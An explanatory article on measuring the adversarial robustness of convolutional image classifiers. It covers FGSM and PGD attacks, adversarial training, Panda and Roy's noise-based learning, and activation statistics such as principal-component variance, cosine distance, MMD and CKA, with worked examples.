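# Measuring adversarial robustness from the internal activations of convolutional networks

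## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and noise in convolutional networks

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which applies small learned filters to the output of the previous layer. These networks label ordinary photographs accurately, but a change too slight for a person to notice can make them give the wrong label. Resistance to such changes is called adversarial robustness. Researchers usually measure it by attacking a set of images and counting how many the network still labels correctly. Some also compute statistics on the layers' outputs for clean and attacked images. Panda and Roy (2019) proposed two such statistics as indicators of robustness in *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness*. They are the share of the variation in a layer's output across images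 that lies along a few leading directions, and the distance that an attack moves a layer's output.

### From an image to activations

Panda and Roy did much of their work with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and that pairing will be the running example. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. ResNet-18 has 18 layers and belongs to a family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

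The first convolutional layer, Conv1, has 64 filters. Each filter covers a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours, so it has 27 weights. At every position in the image, the layer multiplies the 27 values under the filter by the weights and adds the products. Each filter thus produces a 32 × 32 map of how strongly one small pattern appears at each place, and the 64 maps together contain 65,536 numbers. These numbers are the layer's activations, also called its representation of the image. Before the next layer receives them, batch normalisation rescales each map to a common range and a rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero.

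After Conv1 come eight residual blocks of two convolutions each. If $x$ is what enters a block and $F(x)$ is what its two convolutions compute, the block outputs

$$y = F(x) + x$$

followed by another ReLU. He and colleagues added the shortcut because very deep networks without it had higher training error than shallower ones, and a block finds it easier to learn a correction to its input than a whole new output. The shortcut also matters for anyone tracing an attack through the layers. Whatever the attack has changed in $x$ goes straight into the sum, along with whatever the convolutions make of it. (Where a block changes the size of its maps, the shortcut has to resize $x$ first.)

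The original design was for larger photographs and began with 7 × 7 filters and a pooling step. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, a 2026 paper that uses the same public code as Panda and Roy, describes the CIFAR-10 version, which has 3 × 3 filters in the first layer and no early pooling. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes the rest of the layout, in which the maps shrink in three steps while their number grows from 64 to 512.

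| Stage | Maps × height × width | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| Conv1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Block1 | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Block2 | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 |
| Block3 | 256 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 |
| Block4 | 512 × 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| Average over each map | 512 | 512 |
| Class scores | 10 | 10 |

In the table, Block1 to Block4 each contain two residual blocks. The last layer turns the 512 averages into ten class scores, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

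An activation in Conv1 depends on nine pixels, so it can register an edge or a patch of colour but hardly a whole object. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how well layers at different depths transfer to new classes. They split the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into two random halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first $n$ layers of one network, froze them, and trained new layers on top for the other half of the classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Also copying layer three lowered accuracy slightly, and copying layers four to seven lowered it further.

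Part of that loss came from separating neighbouring layers that had adapted to each other. Accuracy also fell when the researchers froze a network's own lower layers, up to the middle of the network, and retrained the rest on the same classes. This effect had faded by layers six and seven, where most of the remaining loss came from features specific to the original classes. The network was not a ResNet, but the broad pattern is why Panda and Roy consider their statistics more applicable to early layers, where the features describe images in general.

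### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, and on purpose, so that a network misclassifies it. "Slightly" needs a definition. The usual one sets an attack budget $\epsilon$, the most by which any single colour value may change:

$$\|x^{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

On CIFAR-10 the common attack budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel value change by up to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

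*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple argument for why so small a budget suffices. Adding a change $\eta$ to the image shifts the output of a linear unit with weights $w$ by $w^\top \eta$. The largest shift within the budget comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$, which moves every input by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the output. With $n$ inputs and an average weight magnitude of $m$, this shift is $\epsilon m n$, so it grows with image size even though the budget per pixel stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, random signs give a typical shift of only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 times smaller for the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

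Applied to a whole network, the argument yields the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ (the quantity that training minimises, large when the network is wrong) with respect to the image, and takes one step of full size along its signs:

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues raised a convolutional network's error rate on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 to 87.15% this way, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to its wrong answers.

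The FGSM attack works, but there is evidence against the explanation behind it, that networks fail because they are too linear. If that were true, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same linear region, a patch of input space where the network behaves as one linear function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two in different regions, with more region boundaries along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

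Since the loss bends, several small steps do better than one large one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step with a smaller size $\alpha$, and after each step the projection $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The set $S$ contains all the changes that the budget allows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point within the budget. They ran it from 100,000 starting points for individual test images, and the losses it reached were nearly all alike. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find images with much higher loss than PGD does. But the runs cannot rule out a few isolated points with far higher loss.

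Both formulas use the gradient of the target network, so the attacker needs its weights. An attack that uses these weights is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows less and commonly creates the altered images by attacking another network trained for the same task. The target network often misclassifies these images too.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

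$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over images. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD training approximates it. Each training step uses PGD to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough adjustment of this kind lowers the worst-case loss. Networks with ReLUs are not smooth, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

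PGD training requires large networks. Small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way could end up giving every image the same label, though ordinary training made them accurate. Large networks also lost some accuracy on clean images. The wide ResNet used for the following figures reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The perturbation budget is 8/255 throughout.

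| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Network used to make the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the target itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the target itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a separately trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images only (black-box) | 86.0% |

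These results are from 2017 and are now interesting mainly for their spread. The same network, at the same perturbation budget, scores between 45.8% and 86.0% depending on the source and method of the attack. Whether an internal statistic "tracks robustness" therefore depends on which of these scores is used to measure robustness.

PGD training takes a lot of computation because every step of the attack needs another gradient. Training on FGSM images takes less, but it doesn't always make the network robust. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can lower its loss on one-step attacks in two ways. It can become robust, or its loss surface can become so sharply curved around each image that a single gradient step no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. They found the second in an ImageNet network trained on one-step attacks. The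 network misclassified 26.6% of images when the attack was computed on the network itself, and 36.3% when it was computed on a different, undefended network.

This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead attacks and make the network look more robust than it is. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes it as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. Images that fool another network therefore tend to fool this one too.

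As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues propose ensemble adversarial training, which adds attacked images made on other, already trained networks to the training data. These other networks stay fixed, so the network in training cannot weaken their attacks by distorting its own gradients. The method mainly improves resistance to black-box attacks; Mądry and colleagues object that white-box PGD still reliably breaks networks trained this way.

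Panda and Roy simplified both ensemble and PGD adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their ensemble consisted of only one other network, which had the same architecture and was attacked with FGSM. Their PGD training used a mix of clean and attacked images, whereas the min-max formula uses only attacked images.

### Three uses of noise

Adversarial training involves searching for the worst change within the budget. Adding noise takes much less computation, and researchers have done it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

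The oldest noise defence adds fresh random noise to each training image. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this as a control on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. FGSM caused an error rate of 89.4% in the undefended network. Training with a random $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ on every pixel gave 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly from the range between them gave 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Random noise failed because its expected effect along any fixed direction is zero, so it rarely produces a hard training image.

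Panda and Roy's learned-noise training (NoL) multiplies the training images by a small set of noise templates that are trained along with the weights. Every batch reuses the same templates, and during training they take on features of the data, such as the centred shape of the digits in MNIST. The templates are no longer random by the end of training, so the evidence that newly sampled noise does little for robustness doesn't settle whether NoL works.

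A third option is to add noise to the activations of a hidden layer. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM-style changes to hidden layers, networks whose activations had no upper limit made those activations very large, so that the changes were small by comparison. A network can't do this with its input. Random noise of a fixed size in a hidden layer would seem to have the same weakness. The placement of noise can matter in other ways too. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, sometimes reduced the failure of one-step adversarial training when applied to the input, but not when applied to intermediate layers.

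### What a measure of activations could tell

Panda and Roy concluded that their statistics could serve as "a valid metric to gauge adversarial susceptibility" in future work. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 much smaller, fully connected MNIST networks against three kinds of one-step attack, plus three networks without any defence. They report that accuracy and internal distances can rank the same defences in opposite order, which is a reason to be careful about how to test a claim like Panda and Roy's. At a budget of 16/255, one group lost 9 percentage points of accuracy to the attack it had trained on, while the FGSM-trained group lost 19. Yet attacks moved the first group's activations further than those of any other defended group.

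But the first group's own attack was weak and changed most pixels by far less than the budget allowed. Under FGSM, that group lost 38 points of accuracy and the FGSM-trained group still lost 19, so accuracy and distance agreed. They had disagreed earlier largely because each defence was tested against a different attack.

A measure of this kind may show what a training method changed inside the network, and it may also predict robust accuracy, but these two claims need different evidence. Comparing a few networks that differ only in their training can provide much of the evidence for the first. Testing the second requires networks that the measure was not developed on, and attacks strong enough for the robust accuracy to be meaningful.

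## How the measures of internal activations are computed

Panda and Roy ran 700 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 test images through a network and recorded one layer's output for each. They did the same with FGSM versions of the images, generated using another network with a budget of 8/255, and then computed their two statistics from the two sets of outputs. Other researchers have computed different measures from similar recordings, and two measures that could both be described as "how far the attack moved the activations" can give conflicting results for the same network.

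### From a layer's output to principal components

Flattening turns Conv1's 64 maps for an image into one row of 65,536 numbers, so 700 images give a matrix $A$ with 700 rows and 65,536 columns. The numbers in a row can be in any order, as long as the order is the same for every image. A filter's outputs at two neighbouring positions are treated as unrelated columns, so moving an object by one pixel can change the row a great deal even though the layer detects the same edges.

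It also matters whether one records activations before or after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, each Conv1 activation is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the rows can vary in at most 3,072 directions, one for each number in the input, however many images one uses. This limit doesn't apply after the ReLU, because the ReLU is nonlinear.

The next step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean over the images. Without centring, the first component would mostly describe the average activation, which is the same for every image. Subtracting each row's mean instead generally gives a different dimensionality, as Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. Centring the columns is the right choice for measuring how activations vary with the image.

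Singular value decomposition then factorises the centred matrix $F$:

$$F = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are the principal components. They are directions in activation space, at right angles to each other, and the first is the direction along which the images differ most. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$, and the variance along component $i$ is $\lambda_i = s_i^2/(n-1)$ for $n$ images. Multiplying $F$ by $V$ projects the images onto the components:

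$$FV = US$$

Each row of the product contains one image's coordinates along components 1, 2, and so on. The 700 × 700 matrix $FF^\top$ has the same information about the singular values as the full covariance matrix of the activations, so there is no need to build the full matrix, which would have 4.3 billion entries for Conv1.

Panda and Roy do not specify how they compute the coordinates of attacked images. The straightforward option is to subtract the clean images' mean and project onto the clean images' components. Decomposing the attacked images separately would give them their own components, with arbitrary signs, so their coordinates would not be comparable with the clean ones.

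However, projecting onto the clean components discards any part of the attack's effect that lies outside them. Seven hundred centred images span at most 699 directions. If an attack's effect on Conv1 before the ReLU were spread evenly over all 3,072 possible directions, the projection would keep only about 23% of its squared length. Decomposing clean and attacked images together avoids this loss, but the components then depend on the attack.

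### Cumulative variance and effective dimension

Cumulative variance is the percentage of the total variance that the first $k$ components carry:

$$\text{Var}_k = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i^2}$$

Here $M$ is the number of components, which Panda and Roy label starting from PC0. The formula has no term for an attack, and they normally compute it on clean images.

The result is a curve with one value for every $k$. Effective dimension condenses the variances into a single number, and researchers use two versions of it. The participation ratio is

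$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is exactly $D$. Adding a component with a tiny variance barely changes the participation ratio, but the rank of the matrix increases to $D+1$ because it counts every component with any variance. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which the leading components typically explained 70–80% of the variance when their number matched the participation ratio.

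The other version is the effective rank, which Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome*, used to compare areas of the human visual cortex. It takes the entropy of the variance shares $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$:

$$\text{Effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Suppose one network's layer has component variances of 6, 3 and 1, and another's has 8, 1.5 and 0.5. Both sets add up to 10.

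| | Variances 6, 3, 1 | Variances 8, 1.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 60% | 80% |
| Share of the first two | 90% | 95% |
| Participation ratio | 100/46 = 2.17 | 100/66.5 = 1.50 |
| Effective rank | 2.45 | 1.85 |

The second layer has more variance in its leading component and a lower effective dimension. The participation ratio is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of variance in component $i$. Moving a share $\delta$ from a smaller component $q$ to a larger one $p$ increases the sum of squares by $2\delta(p-q) + 2\delta^2$, so the ratio falls. "More variance in the leading components" and "lower-dimensional" thus describe the same change, although only the former sounds like a richer representation.

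The share of variance in the first $k$ components and the participation ratio are only guaranteed to agree on which network's variance is more concentrated if one network's cumulative curve is at or above the other's for every $k$. If the curves cross, a comparison at a single $k$ can give the opposite ranking from the participation ratio. For example, variances of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 put 60% in the first component and have a participation ratio of 2.5. Variances of 5 and 5 put only 50% in the first component, but their participation ratio is 2.0, which indicates more concentrated variance.

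### The spectral exponent

In some layers the variance falls with component number $n$ roughly as a power law:

$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$, so fitting a line gives an estimate of the spectral exponent $\alpha$. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) did this for convolutional networks in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, because a theory from neuroscience links low exponents to sensitivity to small changes in the image. They recorded each layer's activations for 2,816 ImageNet images and fitted the line through components 10 to 999. They found the same relationship between robust and non-robust networks when they used components 1 to 1,000 instead.

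A larger exponent means faster decay, more variance in the leading components and a lower effective dimension. If 699 components follow the power law exactly with an exponent of 1, the first ten contain 41% of the variance and the participation ratio is 31. With an exponent of 0.5, the first ten contain 10% of the variance and the participation ratio is 371.

But the exponent differs from cumulative variance because Kong and colleagues' fit leaves out the first nine components, which account for 40% of the total variance in the example with exponent 1. Two layers can therefore have the same exponent even when their leading components differ a lot.

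The regression gives a slope even when the variances do not follow a power law. Ghosh and colleagues therefore report its $r^2$ alongside the exponent. They fit the exponent from component 10 to about 100, with more weight on the earlier components. In the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained without labels, the power law fitted well ($r^2$ above 0.9), but it no longer did after they fine-tuned the network to classify CIFAR-10 images. This result is a reason to ask for the $r^2$ before comparing exponents between classifiers, although conv1 may well behave differently from a final layer.

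### Cosine distance over the first k components

The measures so far describe how a set of images spreads out. To measure the effect of an attack, Panda and Roy compare each image's clean coordinates $c_i$ with its attacked coordinates $a_i$, using only the first $k$ components:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \frac{c_i^{(k)} \cdot a_i^{(k)}}{\|c_i^{(k)}\|\,\|a_i^{(k)}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 for two vectors that point in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Suppose an image has clean coordinates (3, 1, 0.5) and attacked coordinates (3, 1, −0.5). For $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ the distance is 0. At $k = 3$ the dot product is 9.75 and both squared lengths are 10.25, so the distance is 1 − 9.75/10.25 = 0.049.

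$D_{100}$ uses all of the first 100 components, so it does not describe component 100 by itself. The large early coordinates dilute the effect of changes in later ones. In the example, the third coordinate changed sign, but the distance reached only 0.049. $D_1$ depends only on whether the first coordinate keeps its sign, so it equals twice the share of images whose first coordinate changes sign.

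Cosine distance also depends on how far an image's clean activations lie from their mean. The attack above moved the third coordinate by 1. The same shift applied to an image near the mean, with coordinates (0.3, 0.1, 0.05), gives a cosine distance of 0.84, which is 17 times as large as for the first image. A network whose clean activations lie further from their mean will therefore tend to score lower.

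Cosine distance does not depend on the length of the activation vectors. If the attack doubles the clean vector (3, 1, 0.5) to (6, 2, 1), the cosine distance is 0 for every $k$, but the Euclidean distance is 3.2, which equals the length of the clean vector.

### Normalised displacement, neighbours and distributions

Raw Euclidean distance has its own difficulty, which is that it depends on units. A network whose activations are all ten times larger will show ten times the movement. Ismalej and colleagues therefore divide the average movement by the median distance between clean images in the same network:

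$$d_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_i^{\text{adv}}\|}{\text{median}_{i,j}\,\|h_i^{\text{clean}} - h_j^{\text{clean}}\|}$$

A normalised displacement of 1 means that the attack moves an image about as far as the typical distance between two different images. A training method that pushes the classes further apart increases this typical distance, which is the denominator, and so lowers the normalised displacement even if attacks move each image as far as before.

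Nearest-neighbour recovery is about whether an attacked image is still close to its original. For each attacked image, one finds the $k$ nearest clean images, and the recovery rate is the share of attacked images whose own clean version is among them:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[i \in \mathcal{N}_k(h_i^{\text{adv}})\right]$$

Ismalej and colleagues used $k = 10$ with 1,000 images. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter relation, mutual nearest neighbours, in which each of two items must be among the other's $k$ nearest. Applied to attacks, this would also require the attacked version to be among the clean image's $k$ nearest attacked images.

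Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two sets as wholes, without looking at which attacked image came from which clean one. It begins with a kernel, a function that turns distance into closeness:

$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{m^2}\right)$$

The kernel is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones. Ismalej and colleagues set $m$ to the median distance among all clean and attacked points together. Let $X$ be the set of clean activations and $Y$ the set of attacked ones, and let $\bar{k}$ be the kernel's average over all pairs with one point from each of the two sets in brackets. (Within a single set, each point is also paired with itself.) The squared discrepancy is

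$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}(X,X) + \bar{k}(Y,Y) - 2\,\bar{k}(X,Y)$$

The first two terms are the average closeness within each set, and the last subtracts twice the average closeness between the sets. If the sets coincide, the discrepancy is 0. To judge whether a discrepancy is large, Ismalej and colleagues shuffled the labels "clean" and "attacked" 1,000 times and recomputed the discrepancy each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a discrepancy at least as large as the one from the true labels.

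The measures can give quite different impressions of the same activations. Take the networks that Ismalej and colleagues trained on FGSM images at a budget of 16/255, and attack them with FGSM at that budget. In the last hidden layer, images moved by 3.36 on average, against a median distance of 23.1 between clean images, which is a normalised displacement of 0.145. Recovery was 99.3%, so practically every image stayed near its original. Yet the MMD test gave an average p-value of 0.009, which normally counts as clear evidence that two distributions differ. (These figures are for raw activations. Ismalej and colleagues' main results use a three-dimensional embedding that explicitly links each clean image to its attacked version.)

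The p-values also need care because the test treats the points as exchangeable, although they come in pairs. This makes it less sensitive to a small shift that affects every image. When FGSM at 2/255 attacked the networks trained on a differently scaled attack, it moved activations by only 3% of the median distance, and the p-value was 1.000. Two independent samples from one distribution would rarely produce a value so close to 1. The p-value was this high because each attacked point nearly matched its clean counterpart, so any shuffle made the two sets less alike.

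### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) was the answer of Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, to a different problem, comparing layers of separately trained networks. Activation number 5 in one network has no counterpart in the other, so they compared relations between images instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two centred activation matrices whose rows are the same images in the same order. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images in the first representation, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables of similarities, which simplifies to

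$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. To study an attack, one lets $X$ be the clean activations and $Y$ the attacked ones.

CKA mostly reflects the components with the most variance, because it weights each one by the square of its variance. If three components have variances of 6, 3 and 1, their weights are 36, 9 and 1. Suppose an attack leaves the first two unchanged and replaces the images' coordinates on the third with an unrelated pattern of the same variance. CKA then falls only to 45/46, or about 0.98. An attack that works through low-variance components could therefore succeed while CKA stays close to 1.

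A small example shows how the last four measures differ. Three images have one activation each, with clean values of 0, 1 and 4. The median pairwise distance is 3, and recovery uses $k = 1$.

| Attacked values | Normalised displacement | MMD² | Recovery | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 1.3, 4.3 (all shifted) | 0.10 | above 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 0, 2, 8 (all doubled) | 0.56 | above 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
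| 1, 4, 0 (images trade places) | 0.89 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0.25 |

In the last row, every image's activations have moved to exactly where another image's activations were before. A classifier would perform very badly on them, but MMD is 0.

### Scale, rotation and pairing

Rotating the clean and attacked activations together changes none of these measures, and doubling them together changes only the raw Euclidean distance, which also doubles. The measures differ in how they change when only the attacked activations are altered. In the following table, doubling and rotation are about the clean images' mean, and "shuffled" means that the attacked images are no longer paired with their clean versions.

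| Measure | Attacked activations doubled | Attacked activations rotated | Attacked images shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative variance, effective dimension or exponent of the attacked set | same | same | same |
| Cosine distance | same | changes | changes |
| Normalised displacement | changes | changes | changes |
| Nearest-neighbour recovery | can change | can change | changes |
| MMD | changes | changes | same |
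| Linear CKA | same | same | changes |

The first row shows why variance cannot separate clean from attacked inputs. Panda and Roy acknowledge this in an appendix, where the two variance curves for Conv1 coincide, and say that studying attacks requires the cosine distance.

CKA is unchanged by rotation, which suited its original purpose of comparing different networks. If one network's layer is a rotated version of another's, the next layer's weights can undo the rotation, so both networks can compute the same function. When a single network is attacked, however, the next layer's weights are fixed. If an attack rotated all the activations, CKA would remain at 1, but the next layer would receive quite different inputs and the network might well produce wrong labels.

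Rescaling a single map can change all the measures. Suppose one of Conv1's maps is doubled after the ReLU and every later weight applied to it is halved. (In a ResNet, the shortcut has to carry the same change to the end of the stage.) The network would label every image exactly as before, attacked or not. But if the first of three components with variances 6, 3 and 1 lay entirely in that map, its variance would quadruple to 24 and its share of the total would rise from 60% to 86%. Two networks can therefore differ in cumulative variance even if they behave identically.

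Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a similarity score stays the same under all invertible linear transformations, it gives every full-rank representation the same result when a layer has at least as many activations as there are images. Using only measures that are immune to every such rescaling would therefore fail for Conv1, which has far more activations than the 700 images. They also argue that scale carries information, since networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components. This is a reasonable argument for keeping scale in the measure, though it doesn't remove the ambiguity for any particular pair of networks.

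### How the number of images affects the results

Centring the activations removes one dimension, so 700 images give at most 699 principal components with any variance, however many activations the layer has. Cumulative variance must therefore reach 100% by component 699. Panda and Roy's variance plots cover 700 components, so every network's curve must end at 100%, and the curves can differ only before that point. One could not repeat Kong and colleagues' fit on 700 images, because components 700 to 999 would not exist.

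Small samples also distort the participation ratio. Chun and colleagues derived an approximation for $n$ images and $d$ recorded activations, assuming that all three quantities on the right are large and that the rows and columns of the full matrix have uniform lengths:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{true}}}$$

With 700 images and 65,536 activations, a true value of 100 is estimated at about 87, and a true value of 1,000 at about 409, so a tenfold difference between two layers appears as less than fivefold. If both networks are measured on the same number of images, their order should stay the same, but the size of the difference means little. Comparing values from papers with different sample sizes is unsafe.

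The bias arises because the ordinary formula includes products in which an image or activation appears more than once. Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator averages only over products in which no image or activation repeats. They also provide a version that corrects only for the images. This version suits a network layer because one can record all of the layer's activations but not all possible images.

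Kong and colleagues applied cross-validated principal component analysis to brain recordings but, with good reason, not to networks. A network returns the same activations each time it is given the same image, so there is no measurement noise to remove. The results could still depend on which images were chosen, so they repeated the analysis on three random sets of images to check.

For CKA, too few images can make unrelated data look nearly identical. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two matrices of unrelated random numbers. If both have $d$ columns, it reduces to

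$$\text{CKA}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

For 700 images and 65,536 activations, the score for unrelated data is 0.99. Real activations are strongly correlated, so the participation ratio roughly replaces $d$ and the inflation is smaller. With a participation ratio of 31, the score would be about 0.04. But the inflation is not always this small. When Murphy and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with magnetic recordings of human brain activity, ordinary CKA was equally high whether or not they had shuffled the recordings so that the images no longer matched.

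A debiased version of CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues included in an update of their paper, correctly gave about 0 for the shuffled recordings. Its scale runs from −1 to 1. Shuffling is also an easy check to add when comparing clean and attacked activations. The score with the attacked images in random order shows how much of the similarity is unrelated to the images.

Nearest-neighbour recovery also tends to be higher with fewer clean images, because fewer of them can lie closer to the attacked image than its original does. For the same network and attack, recovery at $k = 10$ is an easier test among 1,000 images than among 10,000.

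## Six networks compared by first-layer variance and distance

The claim that robust networks have more variance in their leading components rests mainly on a few ResNet-18 networks. Panda and Roy first published their study in 2018 with four networks and revised it in 2019 with six. They then published a journal version, *Implicit adversarial data augmentation and robustness with Noise-based Learning* (Panda and Roy, 2021). In 2018 they called their training method Explainable Learning and described variance along the leading components as "explainability". In the later versions they renamed the method noise-based learning (NoL).

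### How learned-noise training works

A NoL template is an array of the same size as an image, so on CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 values. Panda and Roy train on batches of 64 images and use 64 templates, one for each place in the batch. All template values start as random numbers between 0.8 and 1. The method multiplies the image in place $j$ by template $N_j$, value by value:

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j \odot N_j$$

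The network classifies the products, and the loss $L$ on their labels then updates both the weights $\theta$ and the templates:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L, \qquad N_j \leftarrow N_j - \eta_{\text{noise}}\,\nabla_{N_j} L$$

Every batch reuses the same templates, so each template multiplies about 780 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images per epoch (one pass through the data) and can learn only what many images have in common. For ResNet-18, the learning rate starts at 0.1 for the weights and 0.001 for the templates. Both rates fall to a tenth of their value every 30 epochs over 120 epochs of training.

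The chain rule shows what shapes a template. For pixel value $i$ of the image in place $j$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial N_{j,i}} = x_{j,i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde{x}_{j,i}}$$

The gradient contains the pixel value itself as a factor. Where the pixel is 0, the template value doesn't change. In MNIST the corners are black in nearly every image, which helps to explain why the templates take on the centred shape of the digits. (This assumes that the code doesn't shift the pixel values before multiplying them.)

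Panda and Roy compared several forms of noise by clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. They either multiplied the image by the noise or added the noise to it, and the templates followed either every gradient or only the negative ones. Standard training reached 88.9% clean accuracy.

| Type of noise | Negative gradients only | All gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied with the image | 87.1% | 85.1% |
| Added to the image | 78.1% | 77.1% |

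The chosen variant uses multiplication and negative gradients. Under the update rule above, a negative gradient raises the template value, so the values can only grow.

A test image has no position in a training batch, so the method multiplies every test image by the average of the 64 templates. No randomness remains at test time, so an attacker faces an ordinary network with one fixed multiplication in front of it.

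PGD adversarial training searches for the change to an image that raises the loss most. NoL instead moves its noise templates in the direction that lowers the loss, so over time the noise makes images easier for the network to classify.

### The likelihood argument

Panda and Roy answer with an argument about probabilities, which they offer as an intuition. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels $Y$ as probable as possible given the images $X$. With NoL, the labels depend on the noise $N$ as well, and Bayes' rule gives

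$$p(Y \mid X, N) = \frac{p(N \mid X, Y)\; p(Y \mid X)}{p(N \mid X)}$$

The right-hand side contains probabilities of the noise, as a generative model would. A generative model describes how the inputs themselves are distributed, whereas a classifier only describes how labels depend on inputs. Panda and Roy therefore interpret training the noise with the classification loss as implicit generative modelling. The network is supposed to learn more about the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images near which real photographs lie. Since the multiplied images lie slightly off this manifold, the network also learns to classify points near it, where adversarial examples are.

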